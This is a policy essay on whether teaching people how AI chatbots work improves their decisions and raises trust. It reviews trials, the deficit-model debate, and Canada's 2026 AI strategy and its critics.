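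Learning how AI works might help people work out for themselves where errors are likely. Someone who knows that models depend on their training text could guess that they will do worse on questions about an obscure village than on questions about Paris. So far there is little evidence that people make that inference unaided. People who watched the video about machines followed the assistant's self-contradictory answers 57% of the time, compared with 62% for participants overall, so they were more alert to one visible flaw. Across all groups, participants followed wrong answers slightly more often than right ones, probably because the questions were about things that few people know and many guess wrongly.

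A course should probably explain briefly how chatbots work and spend more time on the kinds of question they get wrong. Safety institutes and other testers could supply the error rates, as long as they sorted the results by subjects that ordinary users would recognise.

The form of teaching may matter too, but comparisons between studies can't show whether it does because the lessons also differed in content, length and audience. Ayre and colleagues provide the fairest comparison, between an animation and images with the same main messages. Average knowledge scores out of 5 were 4.1 for the animation, 3.7 for the images and 3.1 for the control group. Building a model, as the Finnish students did, takes much more effort than using an animation or images, and nobody has yet shown that it leads to better decisions.

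People remember seeing an AI fail, but a few vivid failures can make them too suspicious. This may have happened to the Estonian students, although Puppart and Aru doubted it, because general suspicion should also have made the students reject clearly more of the wrong answers. The two researchers recommend showing people what chatbots do well alongside their mistakes.

### How much changes, for how long, and for whom?

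| Lesson | Participants | Main result | Time of test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a small model (Pope and Tedre) | 162 Finnish university students, no control group | Mentions of misconceptions fell from 37 to 10 | Within a one-week unit |
| Four-sentence warning (Orchinik and Rand) | 3,208 US adults online | Opinions moved about half as much | Same session |
| Role-playing game (Fan and colleagues) | 274 US adults online | 42% lower odds of going along with the chatbot | Same session |
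| Explanatory text (Puppart and Aru) | 36 Estonian school students | Accepted 63% of right answers, against 81% | Same session |
| Two-hour workshop (Clerc and colleagues) | 116 French school students | Follow-up questions after poor prompts 59% of the time, against 28% | Two days later |
| Health animation (Ayre and colleagues) | 592 Australian adults without degrees | Intention to ask risky questions 2.4 out of 5, against 3.1 | After viewing |
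| Video on language models as machines (Chen and colleagues) | 604 US adults online, in four groups | No change in how often people followed AI answers | Same session |

Learning how AI works most readily changes what people know, how well they resist persuasion and what they say they intend to do. It has less effect on the quality of their decisions, and sometimes makes them worse. The clearest change in behaviour is that the French students asked more follow-up questions, but their marks rose by only about one point out of 20.

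Almost nothing is known about how long these effects last. The French study tested people after two days, and most of the others tested them within minutes. A warning read just before a conversation may work because it is still fresh in the person's mind. If so, it would help more on the chatbot's screen than in a course, although people who see the same notice every day may stop reading it.

These results probably overstate what a national programme would achieve, because researchers pay online participants to read the lesson and remove many who are inattentive. Orchinik and Rand recruited 3,916 people and excluded 456, or 12%, for failing checks for inattentive people and bots. Puppart and Aru removed five of their 42 students for reading the text in under 30 seconds. A public programme would have to count inattentive people in its results.

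A programme also has to reach people. If a warning halves a persuasive chatbot's effect on users who read the warning, but only one user in five reads it, the average effect across all users falls by only a tenth.

The Australian trial comes closest to a test on the general public. Its participants had an average age of 47, none had been to university, and about one in six had limited or marginal health literacy. But they had all used ChatGPT and joined a survey panel, so the trial can't show how the animation would affect people who have done neither. Ayre and colleagues also warned that the animation might get little attention among other posts on social media, and suggested showing it in places such as doctors' clinics.

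Education researchers have run much larger trials on a related subject. *Effects of the informed health choices secondary school intervention after 1 year* describes ten lessons on judging health claims, which researchers tested in 244 schools in Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda with 11,344 students. At the end of term, the share of students who passed a critical thinking test was 33 percentage points higher in the schools that had taught the lessons, and the researchers then followed the students for a year. The lessons were designed for ordinary classrooms, even those with only a blackboard, so a country that can put an AI course online could afford to test that course on a similar scale.

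## Is public wariness of AI a lack of understanding?

Most of the trials tested whether a lesson helped people deal with a chatbot. The Canadian government also hopes that lessons will lead a wary public to use AI much more, and it sees low literacy and low trust as the main obstacles. Lessons can raise trust only if people distrust AI because they don't understand it. If they distrust it because of harms they have seen, or because they doubt the companies and ministers promoting it, a good course could leave them just as wary but better able to explain their reasons.

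### The Canadian government's argument

The argument in the June 2026 strategy by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada has three steps:

1. Canadians have had little training in AI, know little about it and distrust it.
2. Low literacy and low trust are the "binding constraints" on confident use of AI.
3. The government should therefore teach everyone about AI and pass laws that give people reason to trust it.

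The department bases the first step on a global study by the accounting firm KPMG and the University of Melbourne. Canada ranked 44th of 47 countries on AI training and literacy, and 42nd on trust in AI systems. Fewer than four in ten Canadians said they had moderate or high knowledge of AI, and fewer than half believed they could use AI tools effectively. The department adds that 34% of Canadians think AI is good for society and 36% think it is harmful, while half see it as a threat to humanity.

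The knowledge figures are self-ratings, and among German-speaking adults, self-ratings had almost no connection with test scores. So Canadians may know less about AI than people elsewhere, or they may be more modest about what they know.

The second step is weaker, partly because of the department's own figures. Canada ranks 15th in the world for individual use of AI, at 37%. The rankings may cover different sets of countries, but if low literacy and low trust were holding people back, Canada would probably rank much lower for use. Among businesses that don't use AI, 78% say they don't see how it would benefit their goods or services. The department calls this a "translation problem" rather than resistance. A baker who can't see how AI would help her business needs a convincing example more than she needs trust, and there may not be one. A year earlier, the AI minister, Evan Solomon, had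 suggested that many business owners might be hesitating because they lacked tangible evidence of AI's impact, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Canada is a leader in AI research but a laggard in adoption* (2025).

The department lists new laws under trust and AI literacy under opportunity, so building trust isn't officially the purpose of the literacy courses. But the department usually mentions low literacy and low trust together, and readers can easily conclude that the first causes the second.

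Solomon also has an argument that doesn't depend on trust. Soltys (2026), in *Minister Evan Solomon on why Ottawa wants Canadians to adopt AI*, asked him why a government should promote one particular technology. He replied that everybody should have the opportunity to benefit, and compared AI with rural broadband, the public broadcaster and the pencils that schools once bought for every child. On this view the government owes people a chance to learn, and someone who takes the course and decides against AI has still had that chance. He has made trust central too. At a conference in 2025 he said that "adoption moves at the speed of trust", according to Unpublished's *Evan Solomon Wants Canada to Trust AI. Can We Trust Evan Solomon?*

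### Critics who say they understand well enough

In *On AI Safety Concerns, Mark Carney Is Out of Step with Canadians* (2026), technology critic Paris Marx accuses the prime minister and his colleagues of treating public reluctance about AI as ignorance. Marx uses a Vancouver parents' group as an example of opposition that the government has misread. The city's school board has begun giving chatbot accounts to students aged 13 and over, and the group wants a two-year pause until there is better evidence of the effects.

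Marx's main evidence is a list of failures, several of them in government. Canada's auditor general found that a government chatbot for tax questions gave wrong answers about two-thirds of the time. Immigration officials refused a woman's application for permanent residency after the generative AI they used on it invented parts of her submission. Ontario's auditor general reported that AI "scribes", which write up conversations between doctors and patients, had made up details about patients' health. Marx also cites an Angus Reid Institute poll in which 68% of Canadians wanted strict regulation of AI even if it slowed development.

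He concedes that Canadians may not know exactly how a language model works, but argues that they don't need to, because they can see what chatbots and image generators have done. This is a good reply to anyone who expects an explanation of tokens and training to win people over. If a patient's medical record contains an invented symptom, such an explanation would not remove their reason for wariness, and learning that language models can write fluent falsehoods might strengthen it.

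Marx's examples show that AI has caused harm, but they don't show that this harm is why most Canadians are wary. A poll showing that people want strict regulation doesn't show what they know or why they want it. Some of the 68% may have read the auditors' reports, and others may have seen a frightening film. Marx also says little about where AI has worked well, which people would need to know to reach a balanced view.

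The government answers that it is promising safeguards as well as lessons. *New federal AI strategy looks to close 'adoption gap,' build public trust* (Karadeglija, 2026), published on the day of the launch, reported plans for free training alongside laws on chatbot safety and surveillance pricing, in which sellers use personal data to set a price for each customer. The department also promises a legal right to privacy, work on labelling AI-generated content, and a certification programme to help people identify trustworthy AI products. The department writes that people won't adopt technologies they consider dangerous, so it doesn't attribute all of their distrust to ignorance.

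Marx acknowledges most of the planned laws but thinks they cover only a small part of what worries people. They would do little for a small town that doesn't want a data centre or an artist whose work a company has used for training. He also objects that the government's planned age limit for social media won't apply to chatbots. The two sides therefore disagree less about whether the public has real concerns than about which ones the government should act on, and a course can't settle that disagreement.

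*Beyond AI Literacy: What It Takes to Earn Public Trust* (Evidence for Democracy, 2026) announced a panel discussion intended partly to challenge the idea that low trust in AI is mainly a literacy problem. Evidence for Democracy, which campaigns for the use of evidence in government, still listed literacy as something that might affect trust, along with governance, technical reliability and public engagement.

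### The deficit model and the sheep farmers

Long before chatbots, researchers used the term "deficit model" for the assumption that people distrust a technology because they lack knowledge of it, and that teaching them will remove the distrust. Scientists and officials have made this assumption about nuclear power, genetic engineering and microwave cooking.

Its best-known critic is the sociologist Brian Wynne, who studied sheep farmers in Cumbria, in north-west England, for *Misunderstood misunderstanding* (1992). In 1986, rain carried radioactive caesium from Chernobyl onto the Cumbrian hills, and the government restricted the movement and sale of sheep. Officials first told farmers the restrictions would last about three weeks, but they lasted for years. The scientists had based their forecast on the wrong kind of soil. They also seemed to the farmers to take little interest in what the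 farmers knew about sheep and hill grazing. Some farmers suspected that part of the contamination came from the nearby Sellafield nuclear site.

Much of the farmers' distrust came from watching experts' confident predictions fail, so the lesson on radiation that a believer in the deficit model might have offered would not have addressed it. Wynne argued that whether people accept scientific advice depends mainly on how much they trust the institutions giving it. That trust depends on their relationships with those institutions and on how the advice affects their way of life.

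The same could happen with AI. A man whose employer used an AI system to cut his hours might fully understand a lesson about language models and still distrust the government agency that offers it.

The comparison is limited because the farmers were experts on sheep, and their knowledge bore directly on the scientists' mistake. Most chatbot users have no comparable knowledge of how language models work, though a nurse knows what a wrong dose does and a teacher knows what copied homework looks like. Wynne's study also covered one group that had unusually good reasons for distrust, so it can't show how often distrust elsewhere comes from ignorance.

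People do sometimes oppose things because they have the facts wrong, and critics have sometimes been unfair to those they accuse of holding the deficit model. Nerlich (2017) reread a well-known 1985 British report that called for better public understanding of science. She found no talk of dialogue in it, but no contempt for the public either. Social scientists introduced the "deficit model" label later. Wright and Nerlich (2006), in *Use of the deficit model in a shared culture of argumentation*, examined arguments about the science of foot and mouth disease, which infects farm animals. They found that members of the public used the deficit model too, and advised researchers to keep studying it despite its limits.

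### Do people who know more science like it more?

If the deficit model were right, people who know more about science should view it more favourably. *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, 2008) tested this with 193 national surveys from 40 countries. The surveys included quiz questions, such as whether lasers work by focusing sound waves, and questions about attitudes, such as whether modern science does more harm than good. The researchers calculated how strongly knowledge predicted attitudes among people of the same age, sex and level of education.

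Across all subjects, the link was only 0.08, which can be read much like a correlation. It varied a lot by subject and kind of knowledge. The links in the table are calculated from Allum and colleagues' published results. A dash means they had no suitable surveys.

| Attitude towards | Link with general science knowledge | Link with knowledge of biology and genetics |
|---|---|---|
| Science in general | 0.14 | 0.09 |
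| Nuclear power | 0.12 | – |
| Genetically modified food | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Environmental science | −0.03 | 0.12 |

The strongest link in the table, 0.14, means that someone who scores one standard deviation above average on the quiz is about 0.14 standard deviations more favourable to science than average. That puts them at about the 56th percentile for favourability. General science knowledge had essentially no connection with attitudes to genetically modified food, but knowing about genes had a small positive one, which suggests that relevant knowledge matters more. A government that wants to change views of AI would therefore do better to teach people about AI than about science in general.

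A much larger survey, of about 149,000 people, supports the figure for science in general. *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* (Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues, 2024) found that people who knew more about science were more positive about it in all 144 countries except Morocco. The link was 0.16. The knowledge test was crude, since one of its three questions only asked whether people had heard of a vaccine. Canada had one of the three highest scores, so if Canadians are unusually wary of AI, a general lack of scientific knowledge is unlikely to be the reason.

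These studies lend the deficit model some support, but not enough for what governments usually want from it. Suppose that AI resembles science in general, that the link of 0.14 is entirely due to knowledge changing attitudes, and that a course raises knowledge by a full standard deviation, which would be a very good result. Suppose also that each standard deviation of extra trust raises use of AI by half a standard deviation. The last number is invented and probably generous. Then:

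rise in use = 1 × 0.14 × 0.5 = 0.07 standard deviations

The effect gets weaker at each step in the government's reasoning. Knowledge may also not account for all of the 0.14, because people who already like science tend to read more about it.

The averages also don't show that some people become more opposed as they learn more. Allum and colleagues describe earlier British research in which people who knew more about science were more favourable to it in general but less favourable to research on human embryos. In another study, well-informed people held both the most positive and the most negative views of agricultural biotechnology. Knowledge may make people surer of their opinion without determining what that opinion is.

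### When knowledge divides people

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, and his colleagues found a clear case of this in American opinion about climate change. *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy* (Kahan, Peters and colleagues, 2012) compared people's concern about climate change with their knowledge of science and skill with numbers. On average, knowledge made almost no difference. The Cultural Cognition Project, Kahan's research group, reported that less concerned people got an average of 12.6 of 22 questions right, and more concerned people got 12.3.

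The average does not show that people with different cultural outlooks disagreed about climate change, and that those who scored best on the test disagreed the most. Kahan and colleagues' explanation is that one person's view of climate change has almost no effect on the climate but can easily affect how friends and neighbours treat them. Someone who is good with evidence is also good at finding evidence for the view that keeps them in good standing.

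Caitlin Drummond and Baruch Fischhoff found a similar pattern on some other subjects, according to Carnegie Mellon University. More educated Americans were more divided by politics or religion over stem cells, the big bang, human evolution and climate change, but they showed little such division over nanotechnology or genetically modified food. Other researchers have found much less partisan disagreement about science than these results might suggest. In their data, basic knowledge was the most consistent predictor of accepting scientific findings.

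It isn't obvious whether learning about AI divides people along party lines. If people's views of AI don't yet depend much on their politics, now is a good time to teach, because learners have less reason to defend a side. If parties later take opposite positions on AI, the same lessons could leave the best-informed voters further apart. An evaluator could check whether a course moves supporters of different parties in opposite directions, which can happen even when the average view doesn't change.

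### Do people who know more about AI want it more?

In *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025) usually found, across seven studies, that people who knew more about AI wanted to use it less. They also asked 301 people online what they expected, and 64% predicted that people who knew more would want to use it more. All 36 executives they questioned at a European insurance company said they would aim new AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

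| Study | Participants | What the researchers measured | Who was more receptive to AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 countries | Agreement with positive statements about AI products | Countries with less AI expertise |
| 2 | 234 undergraduates | Willingness to use a chatbot for four written assignments | Students who knew less |
| 3 | 401 people online | Use of five kinds of AI tool over six months | People who knew less |
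| 4 | 1,006 US adults | Preference for AI over a person on five tasks | People who knew less |
| 5 | 1,000 people online | Interest in AI products | People who knew less, by a small margin |
| 6 | 1,099 people online | Preference for AI over a person on 26 tasks | People who knew less, especially on tasks that seem to need human qualities |
| 7 | 1,006 people online | Preference for AI over a person on ten tasks | People who knew less on "human" tasks, people who knew more on the others |

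In all but the first study, participants took a performance test instead of rating themselves. The student study measured willingness to use a chatbot on a five-point scale, from not using it at all to handing in its text unchanged. Each extra correct answer on the 25-question test was associated with a willingness score about 0.05 points lower, so a student who got ten more questions right would score about half a point lower.

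The comparison between countries is the least convincing. Its measure of literacy combined indicators such as the number of people with AI-related job titles and the amount of programming activity online, which reflect a country's specialists much more than its ordinary citizens. Average agreement with the positive statements was about 6 percentage points lower in countries with twice the literacy score, and less than 4 points lower after the researchers allowed for differences in income, education and life expectancy.

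Tully and colleagues explain their results by comparing AI to magic. A trick inspires less awe once you know how it works. Someone who doesn't know how a chatbot can write a love poem may feel awe and want to use it, while someone who knows about training data sees impressive pattern-matching. If this is right, the effect should disappear for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities, such as calculations. In the seventh study, the effect reversed for such tasks, and people who knew more were keener to use AI.

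The fifth study is the most useful for judging the Canadian argument because it measured fear and interest separately. As the deficit model predicts, people who knew more about AI were less afraid of its effects on humanity and thought it more capable. But they were also slightly less interested in using AI products. A government could therefore reduce people's fear of AI by teaching them about it and still not increase use.

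None of these studies taught participants about AI, so they can't show that a course would reduce interest in it. The video Chen and colleagues tested, which presented language models as machines, is closer to a lesson, and it didn't change how often people followed an AI's answers.

A later analysis suggests the result is narrower than it first appeared. In *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?*, Inouzhe Valdes (2026) reanalyzed the data from the third study, which had averaged people's use of writing assistants (such as ChatGPT), image generators, productivity tools, website design services and health apps. He confirmed the overall result, then analyzed writing assistants separately from the other tools.

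The pattern was strong for the other four kinds of tool, where the odds that a person had tried a given tool fell by about a third with each standard deviation of extra AI knowledge. The link was weak for writing assistants, and whether it was statistically significant depended on which other characteristics he controlled for. People with very low AI knowledge had a predicted chance of about 27% of not having used a writing assistant in the previous six months, compared with about 35% for people with very high knowledge. For the other tools, the figures were 50% and 82%.

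This analysis reused old answers, so it doesn't show whether the result would appear again with new people. It applies directly to only one of the seven studies. Inouzhe Valdes also chose how to split the tools after the data were public, and such choices can make a pattern look clearer than it is.

Careless answers could also explain part of the pattern. Someone who clicks at random will do badly on a knowledge test and will also report using tools that most people have never tried. This would make people who know less about AI appear to use it more, particularly the rare tools, where the link was strongest. In the student study, 42% of participants failed a check for careful reading, but the effect remained when they were excluded, so carelessness is unlikely to explain everything.

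Together, these results are discouraging for a government that expects AI literacy to increase adoption, at least for chatbots. Knowing more may make people a little less afraid of AI, but it doesn't seem to make them much keener on it.

### Who does the explaining

If Wynne is right that people judge advice by its source, the choice of teacher could matter as much as the lesson. Canada's low ranking for trust in AI systems doesn't show whom Canadians would believe about AI, since someone who distrusts chatbots may still trust a university to explain them. Amii could test this cheaply by giving the same lesson to similar groups and attributing it to the federal government in one group, a university in another, and a public library or an AI company in others. If all the groups learned equally well but people believed the library more, the government would know to put the library's name first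 on the lesson.

The Canadian institute has a conflict of interest to manage. It is part of the department that wants to increase business adoption of AI fivefold, promote Canadian AI companies and have the government buy their products. If the institute's researchers found a serious weakness in a popular Canadian chatbot, the department that ought to warn the public would also be promoting the chatbot's maker. The department has promised "transparent evaluations" of AI models, but that promise is less reassuring when the same minister is responsible for both jobs.

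CIFAR, as a charity, is less closely tied to the government, but its safety programme still depends on the department's money. In the United States, the consortium now emphasises adopting American AI, which shows how quickly a government can change such a body's purpose. If the public had come to rely on the old consortium for warnings, it would have had no say in the change.

The British institute is also part of a government department and depends on companies for access to their models. Teaching people how chatbots work hardly depends on that access, so a more independent body could do it. But the public may have to rely on the institute for a warning about an unreleased model, and in that case the terms of its access should be public.

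Governments can protect the independence of what they publish without giving up access. They did so for the International AI Safety Report by letting its writers make the final decisions about its content. An institute could also announce in advance which tests it will report, so that nobody can quietly drop an embarrassing result. The Canadian institute already advises evaluators to declare conflicts of interest. It could follow its own advice by stating at the top of each public report who pays for it and which companies supplied models.

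### A rival guide to AI

Civil society groups have begun to do some of the teaching themselves. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a progressive think tank, responded to the strategy with what it calls a crash course in AI for concerned citizens. The centre objects to the government's statement that Canadians need to trust in AI's "promise" because it thinks much of that promise lacks evidence. It also complains that the technology industry has dominated the national discussion, with the federal government's enthusiastic support.

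The guide begins, as many official courses do, with the main kinds of AI and how they work. It then covers subjects that those courses tend to treat briefly, including surveillance at work, the energy that data centres use, and who owns the companies. Its six principles include democratic control of the AI industry and a slower pace until there is conclusive evidence that a system is safe and effective. An appendix lists more than 60 policies that campaigners could consider. The writers see some good uses for AI and want workers and the public to have more say in developing them.

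The government wants people to understand AI so that they can use it confidently, while the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives wants them to be able to push back. The think tank would consider it a success if a reader finished the guide and joined a campaign against a data centre, though that would not count towards the government's adoption target.

Independence from the industry doesn't guarantee accuracy. The guide states that language models "merely predict the next word" and are inherently illogical. This description gives readers little idea of what further training, written reasoning and tools have added. A reader who relied on it could underestimate both AI's benefits and some of the dangers that worry the guide's writers. The guide does clearly explain the difference between a chatbot and an agent, and it is more open about its political aims than most courses. A teacher could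 reasonably assign it alongside the government's strategy and ask students to find a claim in each that needs better evidence.

### Dialogue instead of lessons

If distrust comes partly from not being heard, more lessons won't help much. Many of Wynne's successors recommend public dialogue, in which people spend hours or days discussing a technology with specialists, and the organisers are supposed to learn from the participants. A dialogue can include teaching, but it also lets participants question the plan itself, such as whether a hospital should use AI scribes at all.

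Before ChatGPT existed, Canadian officials asked the public about AI in workshops called Open Dialogue, part of the 2021 consultation on AI. The clearest result was the recommendation that led to Destination AI, CIFAR's free course. The course was useful, but teaching the public was also the outcome least likely to trouble anyone in government.

The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, ran a public dialogue on machine learning and published the results in 2017. Participants judged each use of the technology separately, asking who would benefit and why an organisation wanted to use it. The academy drew on their views in its report, though it could only advise the government. The participants' approach suggests a problem with asking people whether they trust "AI", since someone can sensibly welcome it for reading X-rays and oppose it for deciding asylum claims.

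The consultation before the 2026 Canadian strategy was much larger. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada writes that Canadians should have "a meaningful voice" in debates about AI, and names participation as one of three parts of empowering them. But the actions listed in the chapter on empowerment are mostly courses, AI tools, jobs and cultural programmes. None creates a public panel or gives citizens a decision to make. People who asked for slower adoption in their submissions can see that the government chose faster adoption, and they may wonder what purpose their submissions served.

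Wynne himself came to doubt this kind of engagement. In *Public Engagement as a Means of Restoring Public Trust in Science* (2006), he warned that institutions could copy the form of dialogue and miss its point. Officials who hold a dialogue to restore trust have already decided that the public's distrust is the problem, and they may never ask whether their own conduct justifies it. This keeps the deficit model but replaces the public's supposed lack of knowledge with a lack of trust.

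Canada's planned certification programme would be a good subject for a public dialogue that avoids this mistake. Testers can measure how often a chatbot gives wrong medical advice, but they can't decide by measurement alone how many errors are acceptable, or whether a product deserves a "trusted" label if its maker keeps users' conversations. The government could ask a randomly chosen group of Canadians those questions before it writes the rules, and publish its reasons for rejecting any of their advice.
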